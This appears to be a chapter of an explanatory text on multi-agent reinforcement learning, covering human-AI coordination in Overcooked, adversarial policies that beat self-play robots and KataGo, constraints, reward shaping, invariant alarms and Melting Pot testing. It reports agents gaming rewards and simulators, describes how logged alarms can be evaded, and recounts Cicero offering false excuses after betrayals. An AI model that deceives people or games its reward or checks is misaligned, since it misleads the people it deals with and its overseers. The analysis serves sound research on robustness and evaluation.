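*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger test in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for a shared reward of 20. The researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in a population of three, and some with a simple model of a human partner, which they had built by imitating recorded games between people.

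The first test paired the agents with a second human model, built from different recordings. The self-play and population agents did far worse than with partners trained the same way, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Some drop was unavoidable because the human model was worse at cooking. But an agent trained with that same model did much better, so the partner's weakness can't explain the whole drop.

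Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agents trained with a human model did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including many in which the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06, compared with 0.01 without them).

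In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. They waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Training with more varied partners can help. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trained on a diverse set of conventions, was the only one tested that beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. But the training partners' goals have to include the ones people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with many partners, all pursuing high-scoring onion soups. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent ignored this and helped produce worthless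 mixtures of onion and tomato.

### Winning by falling over

Carroll and colleagues argue that agents trained by self-play should cope better with unfamiliar people in competitive games than in cooperative ones. An agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent can only gain when a real one makes a mistake. In their example, a competing agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs, while a cooperating agent expects 8 and gets 1. The argument depends on the competing agent having actually prepared for the best possible opponent.

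*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the blocker only for winning.

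The new blocker collapsed into a contorted heap and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. This blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary one. In a penalty shootout, adversarial goalkeepers also stayed on the ground and beat kickers by making them play badly.

To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's reported position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often the runner lost.

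| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Runners that couldn't see the blocker did worse against an ordinary blocker but almost always beat the adversarial one, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games.

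The trick works less well when the adversary has less freedom to move. In sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when both robots had four-legged bodies with fewer joints.

Training the runner further against the blocker cut the blocker's win rate to around 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had originally. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, which is closer to blocking than what the first one did.

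### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Those robots weren't especially good at their games, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and more search makes it stronger.

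The researchers' first adversary beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9 percent of games by getting it to pass too early. The game ended with a few of the adversary's stones still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules denied KataGo the territory around them. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

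They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. It builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's stones in turn. These now form a closed ring, which the adversary captures. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often notices the danger only one move before losing the ring. The attack also worked against the unpatched program:

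| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a move can take more than an hour on good home hardware. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, so it isn't winning through general skill.

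Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 percent of games, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs.

### Three attempts at a defence

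KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from cyclic positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, while a transformer can relate distant points directly.

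| Defended program | Original adversary's wins | New adversary's wins | Search steps in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | none | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | not reported separately | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | a few percent at most | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer program | 2.5% (at 512 steps) | 78% | 65,536 |

Defending against a known attack was easy, but each defence failed against a new attack. Most of the new attacks were still cyclic, with different shapes inside the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but the networks didn't apply what they had learned about one shape to another.

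A different kind of attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the capture, and a group that had looked dead came back to life. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

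The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 steps but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts attacks that need so much computation with MADRID, a search that needs no training and has exposed weaknesses in the football agent TiZero.

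The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory, so the match is little evidence of whether cyclic attacks still work. It does show how unusual those attacks are, because Shin played with two extra stones, while Pelrine had given KataGo nine.

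### Does convergence remove these weaknesses?

There is a respectable argument that self-play should remove such weaknesses without any special defence. In a two-player zero-sum game, let (π₁\*, π₂\*) be an equilibrium and v the first player's expected return in it. The second player can't gain by abandoning π₂\*, and one player's loss is the other's gain. So for every policy π₂ that the second player might try,

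U₁(π₁\*, π₂) ≥ v

An equilibrium policy therefore has a guaranteed minimum payoff against any opponent. Some forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes one such result for repeated play of a single payoff table, where the learners' strategies, averaged over all of training, get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. If training works this way, an agent trained for long enough should have no serious weakness left to exploit.

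The argument holds only if the game is two-player and zero-sum, training converges to an equilibrium, and training covers enough of the possible positions to find every profitable change of strategy.

Self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi and Overcooked because these games aren't zero-sum. In a cooperative game, both players can lose when one departs from an equilibrium, so an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee a minimum score. The Hanabi agents were close to an equilibrium, since both players share a score of at most 25 and averaged 23.97 in self-play, which means neither could have gained more than 1.03 points by changing its policy alone. They still scored 2.52 with unfamiliar partners, and converging more exactly would not have helped.

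The humanoid games and Go are two-player zero-sum games, but training did not converge in either case. The usual measure of how far play is from an equilibrium is exploitability, which *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as the most that each player could gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over the players. It is zero only at an equilibrium. Replacing the ordinary blocker with the adversary raised the blocker's win rate by 39 percentage points. Two copies of KataGo that take turns going first each win half their games, so an adversary that wins 97.3 percent has gained about 47 points. These figures are minimums, because a better adversary might gain more.

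The theorems also don't guarantee convergence in a practical amount of time. *GAE Falls Short* cites a proof that one family of methods gets close to an equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. That is still too long for a game like Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² states.

Poor coverage of possible positions probably explains much of the failure to converge. Self-play mostly reaches positions that two similar players steer toward. If neither copy of KataGo tends to build cyclic traps, few training games will include one that wins. Gleave and colleagues suggest that self-play can settle in a local equilibrium, where no small change in strategy helps either player but a very different strategy would. An adversary that starts from random play is more likely to find that strategy.

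KataGo's first defence supports this explanation, since adding a few cyclic positions to the training data was enough to stop the original attack. But the later attacks show that when a network fails to generalise from one ring to another, training has to cover a great many rings.

Self-play still reduces exploitability. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents to exploit successive versions of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The opponents earned about 1 unit per round, out of a possible 2, against an early version and less against later ones. Tseng and colleagues hope that training against a population of strategies will work better than ordinary self-play. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), such methods produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained adversary eventually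 beat each of them more than half the time.

### Ordinary weakness or gamed reward?

A critic could accept all this but call these ordinary robustness failures. Neural networks often make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and a program that loses to a strange opponent hasn't gamed its reward.

The critic is right about KataGo's blindness to rings. The reward for winning was correct, the rules were those of Go, and misjudging rings never increased KataGo's reward. No change to the reward or the rules would fix it. The passing trick is closer to the exploits in hide-and-seek, because the adversary won under the computer's scoring rules from a position that human players would have scored as a loss. Restricting passing was enough to stop it.

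The reply is much weaker for Hanabi. A private code earns reward because the training partner shares it, and it stops working with a partner who doesn't know it, just as box surfing would stop working with corrected physics. If a designer wants an agent to play with people but trains it only with itself, the self-play score is a proxy for how well it plays with them. The same code is good play if the goal is the highest score for a matched pair, as in most earlier Hanabi research.

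The fallen blocker is a degenerate solution if the designer wanted a robot that can block. It wins without trying to block the runner, and it can keep winning only because the runner's policy is frozen. But Gleave and colleagues were looking for the runner's weaknesses, so the blocker served their purpose.

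## Constraints on what agents may do

A constraint limits the states an agent may reach, the actions it may take or the way it may behave. For example, the adversarial blocker could win while lying on the ground, but sumo's rule against falling forced the adversary in that game to kneel instead. Designers often add a constraint after seeing an exploit, hoping that the agents will then play the intended game.

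### How designers limit agents

| Constraint | What happens at the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rules or physics | The move stops working | Walls around the hide-and-seek arena |
| Forbidden action | Software blocks or replaces the action | A poker player who may not bet |
| Penalty | The agent can go ahead but loses reward | A charge for leaving the arena |
| Early termination | The episode ends | A walking robot's trial stops when it falls |
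| Human-scale limit | The agent has to act more slowly or see less | A cap on clicks in StarCraft II |

Changing a rule avoids having to decide how large a penalty the exploit should carry. Suppose the StarCraft designers had penalized agents for leaving their zone, instead of changing its boundary so that the built-in script no longer took over. If a win is worth 1 point, and beginners win 5 percent of battles by fighting and 60 percent by walking out, then walking out remains the better strategy under any penalty below 0.55 points. A far larger penalty would stop it, but might also teach agents to keep well away from the boundary even when retreating toward it was good tactics.

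Designers usually forbid actions through a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and the game. PettingZoo, a software library for multi-agent games, has one that trims out-of-range actions to the legal limits and emits a warning. drama-wrapper's *Source code for drama.wrapper* describes a more flexible version, in which a "restrictor" narrows an agent's choices before each of its steps. One restrictor covers all the agents by default, but a designer can give each agent its own and decide separately what happens after a violation.

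Blocking single actions would have been a poor way to prevent box surfing, because seekers surf by climbing, grabbing and pushing, and they need all three for legitimate play. The designers would have had to forbid a combination, such as pushing while off the ground.

Early termination mainly helps learning. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks well for ten seconds, falls, and thrashes on the floor for the rest of the trial. The thrashing lowers the total reward, and the algorithm partly attributes the loss to the good steps that came before it. Ending the trial at the fall prevents the thrashing from counting against those steps.

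In a competitive game, though, early termination can let the losing side limit its losses. If leaving the arena ended a game of hide-and-seek, a hider in full view with 100 steps left could step over the line to avoid losing another 100 points. To prevent this, the designer would have to score the remaining steps as if the seekers had won them.

### The price of leaving the arena

To reinforce the walls, the hide-and-seek designers penalised any agent that went outside an 18-metre square by 10 points. Baker and colleagues don't say whether the penalty applies once or at every step an agent spends outside. It would be a strong deterrent if applied at every step, but nearly useless if applied only once.

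A lone hider that is in view for all 144 scored steps finishes with −144. If it instead takes the 10-point penalty once and stays hidden outside, it finishes with 144 − 10 = 134, which is 278 points better. Each step spent hidden instead of seen is worth 2 points, so five such steps offset the penalty.

If the penalty of 10 applies at every step the hider spends outside, hiding there earns 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while standing in plain view inside earns −1. Over the whole game, the totals are −1,296 and −144. Any penalty above 2 per step would make a permanent escape the worse choice.

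Even with the per-step penalty, a hider can gain from short trips outside. A hider that spends k steps outside loses 10k in reward, but it gains overall if the trip keeps it hidden for more than 5k steps in which the seekers would otherwise have seen it. For example, three steps outside are worthwhile if they prevent the hider from being seen for 16 steps.

The penalty was probably applied at every step, because the game computes its other rewards afresh each step and a one-off penalty would need a record of which agents had already received it. Dharna and colleagues describe a penalty for how far the agents went, which could also mean one that grows with distance. If the zero reward during the preparation phase also cancelled a one-off penalty, a hider could have avoided it by crossing the boundary early.

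*AutoDIME* (2022) uses a simpler hide-and-seek arena, with two hiders against two seekers, and keeps the penalty of 10. It also penalizes agents that take an object out of the arena, which could cover pushing ramps through a wall. The project doubled games from 80 steps to 160. A one-off penalty would have had to double too to stay in proportion to the possible gain, but a per-step penalty grows with the length of the game.

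Where the forfeited points go also matters. If the other team received them, it would be rewarded for pushing opponents over the line. The hiders in the food-guarding game had already learned to push frozen seekers around.

The walls may have done more than the penalty to produce the play the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of the game with different amounts of randomness. All three versions with walls reached all six stages. Of the four without walls, one reached four stages and the others stopped at two. In two of these, a lone hider ran away using boxes as movable shields, a milder form of the endless run. Walls also give hiders something to build forts against, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect as a constraint.

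Penalties can also slow learning. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* reports that its agents learned faster when penalties were lighter. Its seekers trained in groups of two to four, and a bad action by one led to a penalty for all, so most of the penalized agents had done nothing wrong. Such penalties are a poor signal to learn from, although one small project can't show how general the effect is.

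### Letting training set the price

A designer who doesn't want to guess a penalty can state the limit directly. A constrained stochastic game gives each agent i a cost function Cᵢ(s, a, s′) and a limit dᵢ, in addition to its reward. If Kᵢ(π) is the agent's expected total cost over an episode, its problem becomes

maximise Uᵢ(π) subject to Kᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ.

In hide-and-seek, the cost could be 1 for each scored step outside the square, with a limit of 2 steps per game.

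The usual method converts the limit back into a penalty, but with an adjustable price λᵢ, called a Lagrange multiplier, which can't fall below zero:

Lᵢ(π, λᵢ) = Uᵢ(π) − λᵢ(Kᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Training then alternates between the policy and the price:

1. The agents play a batch of games, and the software records the average cost.
2. Each agent's learning algorithm updates its policy, using reward minus λᵢ times cost as the signal.
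3. The software updates the price to max(0, λᵢ + η(Kᵢ − dᵢ)), where η is a small step size.
4. The agents play another batch at the new price.

Suppose that η is 0.01, the penalty for each step outside starts at zero, and the hiders respond fully to each new penalty. At first they spend all 144 scored steps outside, 142 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 1.42. A hidden step outside now earns 1 − 1.42 = −0.42, which is still better than being seen. After another batch the penalty is 2.84, so the same step earns −1.84 and the hiders stay inside. The penalty has passed the threshold of 2, and nobody had to calculate that threshold first.

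The penalty then falls by 0.02 per batch, because hiders that never leave are 2 steps under the limit. After 43 batches it drops below 2, and running away becomes worthwhile again. Smaller penalty adjustments and gradual policy changes can reduce these swings.

The right penalty is harder to find when other agents are also learning. Against seekers that would spot a hider half the time, hiders that stay inside earn an average of 0 per step, and a penalty just above 1 is enough to keep them there. As the seekers improve, the penalty needed rises toward 2, so the multiplier has to keep rising too.

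Constraints also change what equilibrium means. In a constrained equilibrium, every agent stays within its limit and none can gain by switching to another policy that does the same. Proofs that such an equilibrium exists typically assume that each agent can stay within its limit whatever the others do. That assumption fails if the hiders can push a frozen seeker out of the square.

The limit also applies only on average, so a designer who must prevent every escape needs a wall. Running away for 144 steps in one game out of 72 averages two steps per game, so the hiders could occasionally run away for an entire game without exceeding the limit.

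### Extra rewards that leave the best strategy alone

Some extra rewards are meant only to speed up learning, as the StarCraft benchmark's reward for damage was. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which of them are safe for a single agent. The designer picks a potential function Φ(s), a number for how promising each state looks, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

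F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's own discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything between the two ends cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1} = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment.

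In the shield-farming exploit, for example, suppose an enemy has a 50-point shield that agents can strip in one step and that recharges in one step. Let γ be 0.99, and let the potential be −50 when the shield is up and 0 when it is down.

| Step | Event | Reward for damage | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agents strip the shield | +50 | 0.99 × 0 + 50 = +50 |
| 1 | The shield recharges | 0 | 0.99 × (−50) − 0 = −49.5 |
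| 2 | Agents strip it again | +50 | 0.99 × 0 + 50 = +50 |
| | Discounted total | 99.0 | 50 |

Stripping the shield once and leaving it down is worth 50 under either scheme. The potential-based reward makes the second round worth exactly nothing.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to stochastic games in 2011, allowing each agent its own potential function. The extra reward adds the same constant to both sides of the equilibrium condition, so it doesn't change the game's equilibria, but it can change which equilibrium the learners reach. In a stag hunt played on a map, a potential that draws both hunters toward the stag could help them find the better equilibrium, while a badly chosen one could lead them to hunt hares instead.

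If a battle ends with the shield up, the last step must return the potential to zero, which gives the agents a shaping reward of 50. A team that never fires a shot therefore receives the same discounted total from the shaping as a team that strips the shield at once. The guarantee requires these totals to be equal, so that the shaping changes only the timing of feedback and the real reward determines which team did better.

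For the same reason, potential-based shaping can't act as a constraint. If the area outside the hide-and-seek arena has a potential of −10, a hider loses about 10 in reward on leaving but gets it all back, after allowing for discounting, by the end of the game, so running away is as rewarding as before. A penalty that deters an exploit has to change which strategies are best, and no theorem guarantees that it will change only the ones the designer intended.

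### Limits taken from human play

Human players also follow conventions that a game's code doesn't enforce. In car racing, stewards decide after a collision who was to blame, and the rules leave a lot to their judgement. In 2022, Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI described Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that had to race champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo under such conventions. An agent rewarded only for progress and overtaking can gain by shoving rivals aside, so the team subtracted reward for collisions.

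Deciding which collisions to penalize is the hard part. If the agent loses points only for collisions that a formula classifies as its fault, it can learn to cause collisions that the formula misclassifies. If it loses points for all contact, it can become too timid. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for contact and 4 for giving up a place. When a rival dives for a gap and holding the line would lead to contact half the time, the average penalty for holding the line is 5 points, so the agent gives way. A human opponent who noticed this could pass at will by diving for gaps.

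Sophy lost its first team match against leading human players in July 2021 and won the rematch that October. Between the matches, its developers changed the network, the training opponents and some of the rewards, so the win can't be credited to better penalties. Designers of simulated traffic similarly reward cars for reaching a destination and penalize them for leaving the road or hitting another car.

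DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals in matches shown in January 2019, but critics objected to its bursts of fast, exact clicking that no person could match. The version published later that year could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and had to view the map through a movable camera, as human players do.

A limit of 22 actions in five seconds allows 264 a minute, but a cap of 264 per minute would have been much weaker, because an agent could have used all of them in one ten-second fight. The shorter window prevents that, though the agent can still take all 22 actions in a single second, and the cap doesn't limit the agent's precision. Limits like these are meant to make an agent win by strategy, so a designer also has to look for every other physical advantage the agent keeps.

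In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2020, programs flew simulated F-16s in gun fights. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing. It often fired while the two aircraft were flying head-on toward each other. American training rules forbid such attacks because they risk a collision, but the trials did not impose this limit, and the simulator did not penalise near misses.

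Those attacks were degenerate for a designer who wanted a safe sparring partner, but someone interested in wartime tactics might be less sure, because the training rules exist to keep pilots alive in practice and an enemy wouldn't follow them. In 2023, DARPA's later programme flew learned agents in a real jet, the X-62A, against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The agents had to respect the safety norms of human training flights.

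### Constraints as alarms

A constraint can be useful even if it never stops or penalizes an agent. The software can record each violation without changing the reward, and the designer can inspect some games when violations suddenly rise. In a grid game, for example, the code can calculate where a move would land, put the agent back inside the grid if necessary, and count these corrections.

Some of the best alarms are physical invariants, quantities that shouldn't change if the simulator works as intended. These checks would probably have caught several of the exploits described earlier:

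| Exploit | Quantity to log | Ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| Ramps pushed through a wall | Ramps inside the arena | 2 |
| Box surfing | Steps in which a box moves while everyone holding it is off the floor | Near 0 |
| Shield farming | Shield points that enemies regain per battle | Low |
| Built-in AI takes over | Steps in which the script controls the agents' units | 0 |

Such a list is easy to write in hindsight. Baker and colleagues logged how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, to follow the stages of play. When the seekers learned to surf, box movement in the main phase rose only slightly, because boxes had already been moving throughout. The researchers warn that total distance doesn't show direction, and that designing good enough measures will become difficult and laborious as environments grow. The surfing check in the table is far more specific, but to write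 it in advance, someone would have had to suspect that an agent could move a box while standing on it.

Subtracting reward for every alarm would train agents to avoid the alarm, which needn't produce the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the seekers lost reward for each step in which a box moved while everyone holding it was off the floor. One seeker could hold the box from the floor while its teammate rode on it, and the surfing would continue without setting off the alarm.

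Even when the alarm is not part of the reward, a team that discards every run with many alarms and develops the others is selecting for exploits that the alarm misses. This selection is much weaker than training, because it acts on a handful of runs instead of millions of games.

Individual alarms are also too common to investigate. At 1,080 games a second and 240 steps per game, a check that misfires once in a million steps raises a false alarm about every four seconds. An untrained policy may also trigger alarms constantly, for instance by choosing actions outside the legal range. A change in the alarm rate is more informative, especially when reward rises at the same time.

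### Can enough constraints remove every exploit?

For a single agent, there is a good argument that taking options away can't make the reward easier to hack. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. Removing policies can remove such pairs but can't add any. Training could still settle on a worse policy than before if the constraint removed the one it would otherwise have found.

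Banning an action in a multi-agent game can make an exploit more effective if other agents use that action to defend against it. In hide-and-seek, the hiders defended against surfing by locking the boxes, so a ban on locking objects would have made surfing more rewarding for the seekers.

A repair can also make the next exploit possible. Walls ended the endless run, but hiders then got rid of ramps by pushing them through a corner of the walled arena. It is unclear whether the StarCraft benchmark is a second example. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the designers patched shield farming, but Jakob Foerster places the agents' escape from the zone in the first experiments, so they may not have been working around a patch.

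A subtler case comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta AI's Cicero (2022) negotiated in ordinary language, and its designers aligned its messages with its plans so that it generally wouldn't lie about them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that before Cicero betrayed someone, it drafted messages that were honest about the plan, but a filter rejected them all as bad strategy, so the other player received no message.

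In the next round, Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time. Players often accepted this and went on cooperating. The honesty constraint covered what Cicero planned to do, so it didn't rule out silence or a false excuse about the past. Zijlstra thinks the excuse came from the human games in the training data, where people often say such things. The excuse therefore shows a gap in the constraint, but it is weak evidence that Cicero learned the excuse because it exploited that gap.

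Constraints can also block good play. Another Meta agent, Diplodocus, played a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Zijlstra recalled a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, giving up any chance of building new units. It later fought its way back and finished in an extremely strong position. A designer who had watched only human experts might well have added a rule that players must defend their home territory, and nobody would have known that the rule blocked good play.

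The best-documented case of a constraint hiding a solution involves a single agent. Batra and colleagues were looking for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid robot to move forward, and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Simulators normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The researchers assumed the robot could not move forward if neither foot ever touched the ground, then removed the height limit to see what would happen. The robot immediately fell over and learned to glide on its hips, holding its torso and hands up, with its feet almost never touching the ground.

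On a walking benchmark, this gait would plainly be an exploit. Batra and colleagues wanted variety, so to them it was a discovery, and a gait that needs no feet could be useful to a robot with a broken foot. The height limit had made learning easier for years, but it had also hidden this whole class of movement.

### Removing all of one player's choices

Constraining one side of a game can itself do damage. Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by self-play and took actions away from the first player halfway through. The main test used Kuhn poker, in which each player puts in one chip and receives one of three cards. A player can pass or bet one more chip, and a player facing a bet can call or fold. At equilibrium the first player loses about 0.056 chips per game, and in the experiment it lost 0.041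 before the change.

| First player's options after the change | Average result |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.034 |
| No opening bet, but it can call or fold later | −0.065 |
| None: it has to pass, then fold to any bet | −0.926 |

In the last case, the second player learned within about four games to bet every time and collect the first player's chip. The result isn't quite −1 because the agents chose a random action 15 percent of the time. Half of those random actions are passes, so the second player passes by accident in 7.5 percent of games. Those games are decided by comparing cards and average out to zero, so the expected result is −0.925, almost exactly what Kujur measured.

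When Kujur froze both players' learning at the moment of the change, the first player lost 0.141 per game, and against a fixed equilibrium opponent it lost 0.228. These losses were much smaller than those against an opponent that kept learning, so most of the damage came from the opponent adapting to the restriction. Restoring the missing actions reversed the collapse.

The learning worked, although Kujur calls this a failure of self-play. Once the first player has no choices, always betting is the second player's best strategy, so the new result is an equilibrium of the restricted game. Kujur accepts that this is expected and emphasizes the sharp threshold between having no choices and having one.

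The threshold is less impressive than it looks in the table. Kuhn poker has an equilibrium in which the first player never makes an opening bet, so banning that bet took away nothing the player needed. The player kept the one choice that mattered, whether to call or fold. In the study's formula, the protection a choice gives is the probability of reaching it times the gain from choosing well there. For example, if a player reaches a choice in 10 percent of games and gains 0.9 chips by choosing well, the choice recovers only 0.09 chips per game on average.

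Results from other games are consistent with this interpretation. In Leduc poker, a larger game, a player that could call or fold but not raise lost 0.252, compared with about 0.087 at equilibrium. In Liar's Dice, a player with only one legal move each turn lost 0.524 out of a maximum of 1, but a looser restriction hardly affected players' results. In a cooperative target-matching game, the restricted team still earned some reward because its partner had no reason to exploit it.

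Training against a varied population softened the collapse, but larger populations softened it less. The first player lost 0.275 with a population of 3 policies, 0.418 with 5 and 0.598 with 15. These losses are inconsistent with Kujur's claim that larger populations improve the result. A larger population may be more likely to contain a policy that bets every time. For a game this small, a designer can calculate the opponent's best response to the remaining actions before imposing the constraint, instead of running the experiment.

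## Testing agents in varied scenarios

A designer who adds a constraint has to know, or at least guess, what the agents will get up to. Testing in varied scenarios takes less foresight. The designer changes the starting conditions, the co-players or both, runs the trained agents with learning switched off, and compares the scores. The argument for doing this has two premises:

1. An agent with the intended skill will still score well in new scenarios.
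2. An agent with a degenerate solution will score worse, because its exploit depends on something about the training conditions.

A fall in score in a new scenario marks a degenerate solution if skilled agents keep their scores when the scenario changes and agents that rely on exploits do not. Either assumption can fail without the other. A skilled agent may also score worse in the new scenario, which gives the designer a false alarm, and an exploit may work in every scenario tested and go undetected.

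### The Melting Pot protocol

The best-known version of this test is Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) start from how much work it takes to make tests. For a single agent, each new test environment takes about as much work as a new computer game. With several agents, designers can make a new task just by training new co-players.

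The suite splits each game into two parts. The substrate is everything except the players: the map, the objects and the rules of physics. The background population is a set of bots, trained in advance, that the agents under test have never met. A substrate plus a background population makes a scenario. The agents under test are the focal population, and their score is the average return of the m focal players, leaving the bots out:

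R̄ = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

A test runs as follows:

1. Researchers train a group of agents on the substrate, by any method they like.
2. They freeze the agents' policies.
3. The software fills some places in the game with focal agents and the rest with bots.
4. It plays many episodes and averages the focal agents' returns.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, which tests whether the group can absorb a few unfamiliar players. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority and the focal agents have to fit in. A universalisation test fills every place with copies of a single focal agent.

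The designers trained the bots by rewarding them for particular events, such as picking up one kind of item, then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that did not behave as intended. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added roles, so that players in the same game can have different abilities or tastes.

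### A visit to the hare hunters

One of the substrates is a stag hunt played on a map. Eight players walk around collecting green items, which stand for stag, and red items, which stand for hare. When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets nothing.

The items a player carries determine its strategy. A player with three green items and one red counts as three-quarters stag, and earns 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 against a pure hare hunter. Whoever earns less from the encounter sits out the next 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the target of the beam sits out.

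In the test scenario, one focal agent joins seven bots that mostly hunt hare, so the sensible response is to hunt hare too. Leibo and colleagues tested two versions of agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games. During training, agents kept their own rewards in one version and shared them equally in the other. The table also includes an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" agent trained directly on the test scenario.

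| Agent | With its training group | Among hare hunters | Among stag hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRE, own reward | 29.5 | 26.4 | 34.1 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 41.6 | 2.4 | 16.4 |
| Random | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Exploiter | not applicable | 54.4 | 65.9 |

The reward-sharing group had the highest training scores of all the groups tested, but when one of its members was placed among hare hunters, it did barely better than a random agent. On a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the exploiter scores 1, it scored (2.4 − 1.3)/(54.4 − 1.3) = 0.02. The selfish version scored 0.47.

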